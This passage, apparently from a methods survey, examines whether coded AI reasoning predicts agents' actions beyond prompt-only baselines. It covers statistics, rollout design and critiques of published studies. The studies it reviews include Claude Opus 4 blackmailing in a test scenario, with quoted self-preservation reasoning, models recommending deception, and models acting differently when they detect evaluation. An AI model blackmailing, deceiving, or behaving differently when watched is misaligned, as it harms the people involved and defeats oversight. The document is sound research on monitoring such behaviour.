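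The analyst must repeat any selection step in every shuffle. If they keep the best three of twenty codes in the real data, they must also pick the best three again in each shuffle. Trying several baselines, cut points or ways of merging codes raises the same concern, so the analyst should name one main comparison before looking at the test data.

### More prompts or more rollouts

The best way to divide a fixed number of rollouts depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. The table shows the number of independent rollouts equivalent to 1,000 rollouts in the running example. The figures for the average gain assume that the action rates are known.

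| Prompts × rollouts | For the overall action rate | For the average gain from the values code | For a test within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 100 | 23 | 391 | 990 |
| 40 × 25 | 89 | 726 | 960 |
| 100 × 10 | 207 | 876 | 900 |
| 200 × 5 | 369 | 941 | 800 |
| 500 × 2 | 701 | 984 | 500 |

A test within prompts has to remove each prompt's action rate, which uses up about one rollout's worth of information per prompt. For a fixed total number of rollouts, the test therefore works better with many rollouts on fewer prompts, while estimates for new prompts work better with fewer rollouts on more prompts. Very few rollouts per prompt also make the action rates noisy, which can make the codes seem more predictive than they are.

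Cost matters too, since writing and checking a prompt takes more work than running it again. For a fixed budget, the most precise estimate of an average comes from about

*n* = √((cost of a prompt / cost of a rollout) × (variance within prompts / variance between prompts))

rollouts per prompt. If a new prompt costs as much as ten coded rollouts, the best number in the running example is 25 for the average gain and about 4 for the overall action rate. A code whose effect varies more between prompts calls for more prompts and fewer rollouts of each.

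The total number of rollouts needed depends on the smallest gain worth detecting. If the baseline includes each prompt's action rate, a test of one code at the 5% level has 80% power with roughly 3.9 divided by the gain in nats. In the running example, a code that appears in 55% of the rollouts with the action and 45% of those without it would add 0.0029 nats, so detecting it would take about 1,400 rollouts. Sample sizes from tools designed for AUC may be misleading. For example, *powerROC* (2025) compares two models using DeLong p-values, so it has the problems with nested models and repeated prompts described above.

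A pilot with perhaps 20 prompts can give rough estimates of the variance within and between prompts. The prompts set aside for writing the codebook can also serve as the pilot.

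## What published comparisons have found

No study published by early October 2026 appears to make the full comparison, which would sample repeated rollouts, code the reasoning in them, and test on held-out data whether adding those codes improves predictions over a strong prompt-only baseline. Existing studies leave out the baseline, predict something other than an action, or use a single prompt. The most complete design comes from a survey of people judging sunscreen.

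### Predicting decisions without a prompt-only baseline

*Think Before You Lie* tested how well a model's reasoning predicts whether it will recommend honesty or deception. The researchers took texts in which Gemma 3 27B reasoned about moral dilemmas. Half of the texts ended by recommending honesty and half by recommending deception. The researchers cut each text just before the sentence that revealed the decision, which left 996 of 1,237 words on average. Three raters, each Gemini 3 Flash with differently worded instructions, then predicted the recommendation. They correctly identified about 97% of the texts that recommended honesty and 53% of those that recommended deception.

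The two figures have to be read together, although the paper describes the 53% as no better than chance. A rater who flips a coin gets 50% of each kind right, and one who always answers "honest" gets 100% of the honest texts right and 0% of the deceptive ones. An uninformed rater's two percentages add up to 100 whatever the guessing rate, but here they add up to 150. In a sample of 200 texts, the judgments would look like this.

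| Raters' call | Text ends in deception | Text ends in honesty | Share that end in deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deceptive" | 53 | 3 | 95% |
| "Honest" | 47 | 97 | 33% |

When the raters called a text deceptive, they were therefore right about 95% of the time, so they had useful information. The paper is right that the raters got no usable warning from nearly half of the deceptive texts, but that share depends on both how cautious the raters were and how much the texts reveal. Raters who gave probabilities might have caught more deception while raising more false alarms, and their AUC would have shown how much more.

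The 95% also depends on the sample being balanced. The same raters' "deceptive" calls would be right 82% of the time if 20% of the texts ended in deception, and only 48% of the time if 5% did. In the balanced sample, using the raters' call as a code lowers the log loss from 0.693 nats to 0.513. This reduction of 0.180 is close to the 0.193 gained in the running example by adding the values code to a prediction based on the overall action rate.

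Like that 0.193, the gain may come partly from information in the prompt. The raters saw the dilemma as well as the reasoning, and the study reports no results from raters who saw only the dilemma. If about half of the deceptive texts came from dilemmas where Gemma nearly always recommends deception, and the raters could recognise those dilemmas from the description, they could have reached 97% and 53% without reading any reasoning.

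The researchers already had the data for a baseline. They had the model's immediate answers, and in another experiment they sampled five reasoning texts for each dilemma. They also forced an answer before the model had written any of its reasoning. In the dilemmas where reasoning changed the answer, this early answer often already showed the change. It depends only on the prompt and the instruction to reason, so it would have made a good prompt-only predictor.

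A replication on three models truncated the texts more simply, keeping the first 1,000 words of each. The last column of the table assumes a balanced sample.

| Model | Honest endings identified | Deceptive endings identified | "Deceptive" calls that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95% | 70% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 99% | 81% | 99% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 93% | 73% | 91% |

Many of these texts still contained the decision. That probably explains why the raters caught 70% of Gemma's deceptive endings instead of 53%, although the texts were about as long as before.

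Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, come closer to testing coded reasoning, but they measure an association instead of predicting actions. They gave 13 language models six classic moral dilemmas, such as whether to steal food, in three prompt formats. Language models then coded each response by its stage in Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which runs from avoiding punishment (Stage 1) to universal ethical principles (Stage 6). The association between the stage and the chosen action had a Cramér's V of 0.61.

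Cramér's V is the chi-squared statistic of a table, rescaled to run from 0 (no association) to 1:

V = √(χ² / (*N* · (*k* − 1))),

where *N* is the number of responses and *k* is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. For two binary variables, it equals the size of their correlation. In the running example, the values code has a V of 0.60 with the action. The urgency code has a V of 0.43, although it adds nothing once the deadline is known.

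A similar problem could affect the moral dilemmas, because the choice depends heavily on which dilemma the model gets. Nearly all responses broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and broken promise dilemmas, and nearly all followed it in the one about a doctor telling the truth. Responses were mixed only in the lifeboat dilemma and the Heinz dilemma (whether to steal a drug for a dying wife). Kasat and colleagues also conclude that the dilemma drives the choice.

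Some invented rates show how much this could matter. If models broke the rule 98% of the time in the first three dilemmas, 2% in the doctor dilemma and 50% in the other two, knowing the dilemma would lower the log loss from 0.641 nats to 0.296. A code that appeared at the same rate as rule-breaking in each dilemma, but was otherwise unrelated to it, would have a V of 0.57 with rule-breaking.

The actual stages probably don't follow the dilemmas that closely. The average stage for each dilemma ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61, and the lowest was for the stolen food dilemma, where nearly every response broke the rule. The averages varied more between models, from 5.00 to 6.00, so a fair baseline would include the model as well as the dilemma. The coders also classified whole responses, including the choice, so the choice may have influenced the stage they assigned.

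The size of the association is also uncertain because the paper gives conflicting figures for responses below Stage 5. In one table, they make up 14% of all responses. A breakdown by model shows them for only two of the 13 models, at about 11% each, which would be less than 2% overall. If the lower figure is right, a V of 0.61 would have to come mostly from the difference between Stages 5 and 6. Yet the paper also reports that, for most models, rule-breaking doesn't rise steadily with the stage.

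With three responses per model and prompt, Kasat and colleagues could have compared stages and actions within prompts. Only prompts where a model's three choices differed would have contributed to that comparison, and there may have been few of them.

### Comparisons on the same prompt

In *REACT*, a study of how to make reasoning models respond more safely to harmful requests, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 467 pairs of responses, each with one safe and one unsafe response to the same prompt. Because both responses in a pair share a prompt, the prompt cannot explain why one is safe and the other is not. The researchers tested several predictors on 46 pairs that were not used to fit them.

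| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words of the prompt | 0.500 |
| Model's internal state before the reasoning | 0.500 |
| Model's internal state early in the reasoning | 0.698 |
| Length alone | 0.826 |
| Words of the reasoning | 0.966 |

The prompt-only AUC of 0.500 follows from the design. Every prompt appears once with each label, so a predictor given only the prompt assigns the same set of scores to the safe and unsafe responses. Any AUC above 0.500 must come from information in the response. The other figures are less exact, because with only 46 test pairs an AUC of 0.826 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.09.

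The 0.966 is less impressive than it would be for predicting a later action, because the labels describe the response itself, including its reasoning. In the paper's main experiments, for example, a response counts as safe only if a judge model finds both the reasoning and the answer safe. Reasoning that lists the steps of a crime may therefore count as unsafe whatever the model does next. The words of the reasoning then predict a label that partly describes them, and a code that includes the action has a similar problem.

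Differences between the sources of the texts can also help a predictor. In another version of the test, Zhang and colleagues paired newly generated safe responses with unsafe ones from the original data. Predicting from length alone then gave an AUC of 0.882, and predicting from the words of the reasoning gave 0.942. Some of this predictive power may come from differences in style between the two sources, and Zhang and colleagues caution that simple surface features are strong predictors in every version.

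Any study of codes should include text length, because a longer text gives coders more chances to find a value or a belief. A code can therefore predict the action simply because it is more common in long texts. Length doesn't belong in the prompt-only baseline, but adding it in a separate model before adding the codes would show whether they improve prediction beyond a word count.

The paired test also leaves more to predict beyond the prompt than ordinary use does. Each prompt in the test has one safe and one unsafe response, as if its action rate were 50%. Prompts that always produce safe responses, or always unsafe ones, are left out because their responses can't form a pair.

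Anthropic ran one blackmail prompt 500 times on Claude Opus 4 and published enough counts to calculate how much the model's statements about its situation help predict whether it blackmails. In about 431 runs, Claude stated either that the situation was real or that it was an evaluation. It blackmailed in about 80 of these, or 18.6%. Always predicting this rate gives a log loss of 0.480 nats. Predicting from Claude's statement lowers the loss to 0.352, a gain of 0.128 nats or 27%, with an AUC of 0.80.

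These figures are close to those of the values code in the running example. The calculation fits and scores the prediction on the same runs, but with one code and 431 runs the bias is only about 0.001 nats. A bigger limitation is that the figures come from one prompt, so they can't show how the gain varies between prompts. That prompt tells the model to consider whether it is in an evaluation, and the same code might add much less without that instruction. The calculation also leaves out about 69 runs that made neither statement.

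In the simulated laboratory, coding whether Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning mentions a possible test appears to improve predictions of secret interference by only 0.003 nats. With 20 runs, even a useless code would appear to improve them by about 0.025 nats on average, when measured on the data used to fit it.

### Internal states at the start of the reasoning

Zhang and colleagues also made a comparison similar to one between nested models. They trained classifiers on the internal states of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to predict whether its full response to a harmful request would be unsafe. One classifier used the state at the end of the prompt. Others used the state at the third or fifth token of the reasoning, alone or together with the prompt state. The table gives their AUCs on two sets of requests.

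| Predictor | StrongREJECT (272 requests) | SORRY-Bench (449 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.648 | 0.659 |
| Third token | 0.714 | 0.676 |
| Fifth token | 0.750 | 0.675 |
| Prompt and third token | 0.722 | 0.692 |
| Prompt and fifth token | 0.747 | 0.699 |

Adding the state at the fifth token raised the AUC by 0.099 on the first set and 0.040 on the second. The model had written almost none of its response by then, so this test is much less circular than the one with paired texts. But it uses internal states instead of codes, and the improvement may come largely from the prompt.

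The model's opening words hardly vary. In 819 responses to StrongREJECT requests, the first token was "Okay" 85% of the time, the second was always a comma, and the third was almost always "so". An internal state depends only on the prompt and the tokens written so far, so when those tokens are identical across responses, the state adds no information beyond the prompt. The third-token state therefore probably predicts better mainly because the model has processed the request further. This state would be a stronger prompt-only baseline, which codes would have to outperform. The fifth token varies more, with the most common choice appearing in 58% of responses, so its state may reveal somewhat more about the individual response.

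A single word can still change the outcome substantially. When Zhang and colleagues altered the model's state at the third token to make it safer, the next word usually changed from "I" to "the". Replacing that word without altering the state raised the share of safe responses to StrongREJECT requests by 49.6 percentage points, compared with 50.7 points for the full intervention. But without intervention, the model wrote "I" at this position about 95% of the time.

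That makes the word a weak predictor in ordinary rollouts. Suppose 5% of rollouts contained the safer word, and it raised the rate of safe responses from 29% to 80%. Ignoring differences between requests, coding whether the word appears would lower the log loss by only about 0.026 nats, or 4%, because most rollouts would be coded the same way.

### Coded reasons in a survey of people

The survey in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026) comes closest to the full design. Pandey and Jajoo asked 94 women in India to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy each of three sunscreens, and then to explain each rating. The sunscreens were an Ayurvedic one, one from a dermatologist and an expensive Korean one. This gave 282 ratings with written reasons.

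A language model coded the reasons without seeing the ratings. The seven codes covered price, trust in the evidence, natural ingredients, prestige, suitability for Indian skin and climate, daily use, and safety. Each code was +1 if the woman gave it as a reason to buy the product, −1 if she gave it as a reason not to, and 0 if she didn't mention it. A larger language model checked the texts that seemed hardest to code.

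The baseline model used each woman's background, personality and sunscreen habits, and the product's features. The larger model also used the codes. Both were ridge regressions, which are linear regressions with a penalty on large weights. Pandey and Jajoo used five-fold cross-validation and kept all of a woman's answers in the same fold. The AUC in the table measures how well each model separates ratings of 4 or 5 from lower ones.

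| Predictors | Average error in the rating | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Background and product | 0.863 | 0.628 |
| Background, product and codes | 0.625 | 0.882 |
| Background, product and two other ratings | 0.717 | 0.762 |
| Background, product, two other ratings and codes | 0.564 | 0.902 |

The codes reduced the error by 28%. A bootstrap that resampled whole respondents gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.172 to 0.299 points for the reduction, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The two other ratings in the table are how believable and how different the woman found the product. When the baseline included these, the codes raised AUC by 0.140 instead of 0.254. The codes added less to a stronger baseline here too, although these ratings were reactions to the product and so wouldn't count as prompt information.

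The main weakness is that the women wrote their reasons after giving the rating, so the rating may have shaped the reasons. Someone who has just rated a product 2 out of 5 will look for something wrong with it. The equivalent for a language model would be coding an explanation the model writes after sending the file. The coding rule adds to this problem because a code of +1 means by definition that the reason favours buying. Pandey and Jajoo did remove codes that directly stated an intention to buy. Restoring them raised the AUC only from 0.902 to 0.917, but the remaining codes may already carry much of the same information.

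Each woman also rated each product only once, so nobody can know how her ratings would have varied if she had repeated them. The codes could therefore reflect stable preferences, such as a dislike of herbal products, that the weak baseline missed.

Two smaller design choices may favour the codes. Pandey and Jajoo drew up the codebook from all the written reasons, including those later used for testing, although they didn't use the ratings. The main test held out respondents but not products, so it applies to new people judging the same three sunscreens. Both authors work for the company Kairosity, and an independent replication with other products would be useful.

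One of their controls would also work well in studies that predict a language model's actions. They asked a language model to guess each woman's codes from only her background and the product, then used the guesses in place of the real codes. On 30 difficult cases, the average error was 2.276 with the guessed codes, 1.278 with the real codes, and 1.760 with every code set to zero. The guesses tended to repeat the product's selling points, even for women who had rejected those points.

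A coder could guess each rollout's codes from the prompt alone. The analyst would then fit one model with the guessed codes and another with the real ones. The real codes would probably reflect the prompt if both sets improved the baseline equally, and would more likely reflect what happened in the individual rollout if only the real codes improved it.

### Explanations and answers to related questions

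Mayne and colleagues score how much a model's explanation of one answer helps predict its answer to a similar question. Their measure, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of a predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

Mayne and colleagues took 7,000 pairs of questions from seven data sets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The two questions in a pair differ in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Adding the model's explanation removed between 11.0% and 36.5% of the predictors' errors, depending on which of the 18 models they were predicting. They report reaching the same conclusion when they used the models' reasoning instead of explanations written for users.

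Dividing by the remaining errors makes results with different baselines look more comparable, but it doesn't correct for a weak baseline, as the two codes in the running example show.

| Code | Baseline | Accuracy without the code | Accuracy with it | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Overall action rate | 50.0% | 71.3% | 43% |
| Urgency | Per-prompt action rates | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0% |
| Values | Overall action rate | 50.0% | 80.0% | 60% |
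| Values | Per-prompt action rates | 76.7% | 86.7% | 43% |

The urgency code with a weak baseline and the values code with the best possible baseline both score 43%. A reader who saw only these scores would think the codes equally useful.

NSG also becomes unstable when the baseline is very accurate. If predictors are right 98% of the time without the explanation, one extra correct prediction per hundred raises NSG by 50 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge this and advise choosing the predictors and questions carefully.

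Any explanation might help a predictor think about the question, even if it contains no information about the model being studied. To test for this, the researchers also gave predictors explanations from other models that had chosen the same answer. The models' own explanations consistently helped more, even when the other model was stronger. This is good evidence that explanations contain some information about how the model that wrote them makes decisions.

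A model's explanation can also mislead predictors. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five were wrong after reading it. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved into the men. A code such as "prefers not to intervene" would have led to the wrong prediction. Each model answered each question only once, though, so some of these reversals could be random variation between runs.

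Random variation also limits how high NSG can be. Suppose a model gives its most common answer to each question 90% of the time. An explanation from a run on another question can't reveal which answer the next run will happen to give, so no predictor can be right more than 90% of the time. If the baseline accuracy is 80%, a perfect explanation has an NSG of only 50%.

Coded reasoning doesn't have this limit, because the codes and the action come from the same rollout. For the same reason, NSG can't replace the full comparison. A high NSG suggests that explanations describe how a model responds across similar questions. Codes might predict the action well on a single prompt without describing that pattern, and the reverse is also possible.

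### The studies side by side

| Study | Predictor and outcome | Baseline | Data held out | Main result | What the full design would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Think Before You Lie* | Raters read shortened reasoning and predict a recommendation | None | Not needed, as the raters had no training on these texts | 97% of honest and 53% of deceptive endings identified | Raters who see only the dilemma |
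| Kasat and colleagues | Coded moral stage and chosen action | None | None | V = 0.61 | A baseline with the dilemma and the model, and held-out prediction |
| Anthropic's blackmail runs | Stated belief about the situation and blackmail | Overall rate on one prompt | None | Log loss falls from 0.480 to 0.352 | Many prompts and held-out runs |
| Zhang and colleagues, paired responses | Words of the reasoning and a safety label | Words of the prompt | 46 pairs | AUC of 0.966 against 0.500 | An action recorded separately from the reasoning |
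| Zhang and colleagues, internal states | State at the fifth token and safety of the whole response | State at the end of the prompt | Two sets of requests | AUC rises by 0.099 and 0.040 | Codes, and repeated rollouts of each request |
| Pandey and Jajoo | Coded reasons and people's purchase ratings | Background and product features | Whole respondents | AUC rises from 0.628 to 0.882 | Language model rollouts, with reasons written before the choice |
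| Mayne and colleagues | Explanation of one answer and the answer to a similar question | Both questions and the first answer | Not needed, as the predictors had no training on these pairs | 11.0% to 36.5% of errors removed | Codes and actions from the same rollout |

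## What a gain or its absence means

When codes improve prediction, the analyst still has to find out why. The table lists four explanations in the order to check them. Leaked decisions come first because they would pass every later check. A statement in the reasoning such as "I'll send the file" improves prediction on every prompt, even when the analyst knows exactly how often the model takes the action on each one.

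| Explanation for a gain | Check | Pattern if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The codes contain the decision | Drop codes that restate the choice, and code only the text before the first stated decision | Most of the gain disappears |
| The prompt baseline is weak | Use per-prompt action rates from separate rollouts as the baseline | The gain shrinks towards zero |
| Length stands in for content | Add the length of the reasoning to both models | The gain shrinks, and length alone predicts about as well as the codes |
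| The codes carry information about individual rollouts | Shuffle the codes among rollouts with the same prompt and similar length | The real gain exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones |

Reasoning can reveal a model's decision without stating it. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. The researchers replaced every number in the reasoning with an X, because the numbers would have revealed where the estimate fell. A language model then coded the reasoning for whether the estimating model admitted or denied being influenced.

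Their results also show why length is hard to interpret. For most models, longer reasoning went with less bias towards the good cause. But models tended to reason longer when their first estimate fell on the bad side, so the answer may partly determine the length. If adding length as a predictor shrinks the gain from codes, the codes may just have been more common in long texts, or length may carry some of the same information about the action. Coding only the first 300 tokens of every text helps separate these possibilities.

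### When the codes add nothing

An analyst can take a gain near zero to mean that the reasoning is unrelated to the action only after ruling out three other explanations.

| Explanation for no gain | Check | Pattern if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Actions hardly vary on each prompt | Average the entropy of the per-prompt action rates | The average is close to zero |
| The codes are noisy or ill-chosen | Recode a sample, and let a reader predict the action from the text before the decision | Coders disagree, or the text predicts the action and the codes don't |
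| There are too few prompts | Calculate a confidence interval by resampling prompts | The interval includes gains large enough to matter |
| The reasoning is unrelated to the action | Generate the action several times from the same reasoning text | Every text on a prompt leads to the same action rate |

A small change to a coding rule can change the resulting codes. In Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, GPT-5.4 rated whether models' outputs showed awareness of being tested, once on a scale from 0 to 3 and once on a scale from 0 to 100. For instruction-trained versions of Olmo 3, roughly 3% to 6% of outputs scored above zero on the 0-to-3 scale, compared with 57% to 67% on the 0-to-100 scale. Agreement between the two sets of ratings, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.03 to 0.06.

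A reliable code can also fail to improve prediction because it combines opposite signals. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates a model's remarks that its capabilities are being tested from remarks that its safety is being tested. On one set of requests, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often after remarks about capability tests than after remarks about safety tests. A single code for both kinds of remark could show no gain if their effects cancelled out.

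A rare code can improve prediction only slightly, because the gain can't exceed the code's entropy. Nemotron3-49B showed signs of test awareness in only 0.17% of its outputs on Heidari and colleagues' short scale, so a code for test awareness could lower the log loss there by at most 0.013 nats.

The last check in the table tests the reasoning text instead of the codes. Suppose a prompt has an action rate of 50%. The analyst takes ten of its reasoning texts, cuts each one off before the stated decision, and has the model continue each one 20 times. If every text leads to the action about half the time, the reasoning up to that point carries no information about the action, so no codebook could improve the prediction. If some texts nearly always lead to the action and others almost never do, the reasoning contains information about the action that the codes don't capture.

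### An invented report

Suppose a team runs 60 prompts like those in the running example, 50 times each. Its baseline records only whether the user mentions a deadline, and the team adds four codes. The first two are the urgency and values codes. The third, "says it will send the file", matches the action in 90% of rollouts. The fourth, "discusses who is asking", appears in 80% of long reasoning texts and 20% of short ones, whatever the agent does. The reasoning is long in 70% of rollouts where the agent sends the file and 30% of those where it doesn't. Otherwise, the codes occur independently for a given prompt and action.

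The team reports that the codes reduce log loss by 64%. The checks in the table run in sequence and assume the best possible models and accurate action rates.

| Step | Log loss without codes | Log loss with codes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 0.516 | 0.187 | 0.329 |
| Drop the stated choice | 0.516 | 0.361 | 0.155 |
| Use per-prompt action rates as the baseline | 0.448 | 0.323 | 0.125 |
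| Add length to both models | 0.400 | 0.301 | 0.099 |

When both models include length, less than a third of the reported gain remains, and all of it comes from the values code. On its own, the code "discusses who is asking" improves on the action rates by 0.017 nats, but it adds nothing once length is included. Shuffling the codes among a prompt's long rollouts, and separately among its short ones, would give gains close to zero, so the remaining 0.099 nats is information about individual rollouts.

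The urgency code doesn't improve on predictions made from each prompt's action rate. There was room for it to do so, since 0.448 nats remain to be predicted once the prompt is known. With 3,000 rollouts, a test has 80% power to detect a gain of about 0.0013 nats. If a second coder mostly agrees about which texts mention urgency, the team can conclude that these mentions are unrelated to the action on a given prompt.

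### Prediction and cause

Even the 0.099-nat gain doesn't show that ranking the task above the rule makes the agent send the file. The agent might decide in its opening words to send the file and then write a justification, which would predict the action just as well as a real cause would.

A model's internal state just before the reasoning is the same in every rollout on a prompt, apart from small numerical differences, so a choice fixed at that point can't explain why two rollouts differ. If codes from the full reasoning text predict how actions differ between rollouts on the same prompt, something in that text must influence the action, though not necessarily the sentence that received the code.

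Resampling can test a particular sentence. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, define the effect of a type of sentence on a yes-or-no decision as the average of

*p*(yes | text up to and including the sentence) − *p*(yes | text before the sentence).

They used this measure to study how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview job applicants. They let the model continue once from each sentence of many reasoning texts, then averaged over groups of similar sentences. Measuring a single sentence in one text takes many continuations from just before and just after it. In the running example, when the deadline is this week, the agent sends the file in 80% of rollouts with the values code. The coded sentence adds only 2 percentage points if the agent already sends the file in 78% of continuations from just before it, but 30 points if the agent sends it in 50%.

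Macar and colleagues applied a related method to the blackmail scenario, using four open-weight models and 20 reasoning texts per model that ended in blackmail. Models often repeat an idea after it is removed, so the researchers kept resampling until it stayed absent. Removing statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", barely changed the distribution of outcomes (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Removing sentences that planned the blackmail changed it more. A code for self-preservation might still predict blackmail well if models tend to write such statements when they are already likely to blackmail.

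The effect of an edit also depends on whether the researcher or the model wrote the new text. Sentences that Macar and colleagues wrote by hand to discourage blackmail had little effect on average. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. A failed handwritten edit is therefore weak evidence that an idea has no influence.

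### Choices that are readable before the reasoning

In several studies, a model's internal state predicted its answer before the model wrote any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five instruction-tuned models with up to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They trained *probes*, which are simple classifiers, to predict the final answer from the model's internal activations at the last token before the reasoning.

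| Question | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Does a historical statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 |
| Is a social interaction acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 |
| Is a statement about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688–0.878 |

The probes did worst on the logic questions, where reasoning generally improved accuracy the most. Cox and colleagues then *steered* the models by adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model wrote. This often reversed correct answers, and more often than random directions of the same size did. The effect of random directions generally levelled off near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The models sometimes invented facts to support the new answer, and sometimes stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

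This is good evidence that the direction influences the answer, but weaker evidence that the model commits to an answer early. The steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have influenced that answer directly. It also had little success in the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tried. Replacing the reasoning with a misleading version reversed more than half of the anachronism answers in every model, so an answer that is predictable in advance can still change.

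*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, that had to decide whether to call a tool. Probes predicted the decision before the first token of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. These early predictions matched the probes' predictions at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

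Steering changed 7% to 79% of decisions according to the paper's abstract, and 11% to 79% at the strongest settings in its table. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play a song, but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it set the volume to 100 and reasoned that this must be what the user wanted. Steering led to both the reasoning and the action, so the reasoning would predict the action without being its original cause.

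These probes use only the prompt, so the limit set by the true action rates applies to them too. Even when their AUC is high, the amount that codes could add varies widely. Suppose half of the prompts have an action rate of 10% and half have a rate of 90%. The best possible AUC from the prompt alone is 0.90, and codes could still lower the log loss by up to 0.325 nats. With rates of 1% and 99%, the best AUC is 0.99, and codes could lower the log loss by at most 0.056 nats.

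Coded reasoning can add a lot to a prediction based on the prompt's text even when the model's internal state determines the action. Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, predicted whether two models would solve mathematics problems using step-by-step reasoning. They generated the answers at a temperature of zero, so each prompt had essentially one outcome and a perfect prompt-only predictor would always be right. Yet BERT, given the text of the question, was right only 53.5% to 69.1% of the time, compared with 60% to 76.4% for probes on the models' activations. Codes could add a lot to a baseline like BERT just by revealing what the model had computed from the question, but they would add nothing to a baseline that already gave the true action rates.

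### Voiced awareness of being tested

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often in runs where it stated that it was in an evaluation, even though every run had the same prompt. Researchers disagree about whether such statements cause safer behaviour, and Heidari and colleagues review the evidence on both sides.

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that voiced awareness had only a limited causal effect on open-weight reasoning models. They compared reasoning that the models produced themselves and also inserted text about testing into the reasoning. Aranguri and Bloom (2026), by contrast, found that voiced awareness was associated with safer behaviour across models, and that it caused Kimi K2.5 to refuse more requests on FORTRESS, a safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning about being evaluated made models take fewer covert actions. Hobbhahn (2025) likewise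 reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing test awareness increases covert harmful behaviour and injecting it decreases such behaviour.

The difference may come partly from the method. Inserted text can understate an effect, as Macar and colleagues found with their handwritten sentences. But the method can't fully explain the difference, because Knecht and colleagues also used the models' own reasoning. The studies also used different models and tasks, and may have counted different mixtures of remarks about capability tests and safety tests.

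Betley and colleagues changed the prompt instead. They repeated the donation experiment on some of the models with an opening line saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. The line reduced the bias on average. Without it, rollouts that mentioned a test were also somewhat less biased than the others. Telling a model about a test can therefore change its behaviour, but the model could respond to the line without writing about it, so the effect of mentioning the test remains unclear.

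Experiments on specially trained models show that what a model writes in its reasoning can predict its action very well without being necessary for that action. Researchers have trained models to use Python type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) more often when they are being evaluated. *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness* finds that, by default, nearly all the extra type hints in such models come with a remark about being evaluated. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, resampled the reasoning of a similar model until they could detect no such remarks. The model still had a 7.0% gap in type hints between evaluation and deployment, and a smaller model had a 65.3% gap. Because these models were deliberately trained to behave this way, the results show that such behaviour is possible but don't establish how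 common it is.

The prompt may also largely determine whether a model voices awareness of being tested. Heidari and colleagues conclude this from Aranguri, *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, which measures how likely a model is to write a sentence about being tested and finds a signal before any reasoning. Much of this code's apparent value across different prompts could therefore disappear with a better prompt baseline. That wouldn't affect the gap in the blackmail runs, because they all used one prompt.

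### Other models, prompts and settings

The same statement in a model's reasoning can mean different things in different models. In the donation experiment, Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often admitted in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good cause. Claude models more often wrote that they were ignoring the threshold, but their estimates still shifted towards the good cause. A code for "says it ignores the threshold" might therefore predict unbiased answers in one model but not in another.

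Relying on the old weights can then make predictions worse. Suppose the values code appears in half of a new model's rollouts and is unrelated to the action. On a prompt with a 50% action rate, a predictor fitted to the old model would forecast an 80% chance of the action when the code is present and 20% when it is absent. Its log loss would be 0.916 nats, compared with 0.693 for a predictor that ignores the code.

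Further training can change how often a code appears, even within a model family. On Heidari and colleagues' short scale, signs of test awareness rose from 0.9% of outputs in the base version of Olmo 3 32B to 6.1% in its final reasoning version. The wording of the prompt also affects how often a code appears. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds almost no voiced awareness in most open-weight models on agentic misalignment scenarios. Removing system-prompt instructions that told models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. The blackmail prompt contained such an instruction.

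Sampling settings change how much there is to predict beyond the prompt. Suppose the action depends on a single word that the model picks 10% of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, it picks that word about 1.2% of the time, and the most that codes could add falls from 0.325 nats to 0.066. At a temperature of 0, the rollouts on a prompt are essentially identical, so codes can't add anything to the action rates. Afzal and colleagues used a temperature of 0, Cox and colleagues 0.7, and Betley and colleagues 1, so their results reflect different amounts of variation within prompts.

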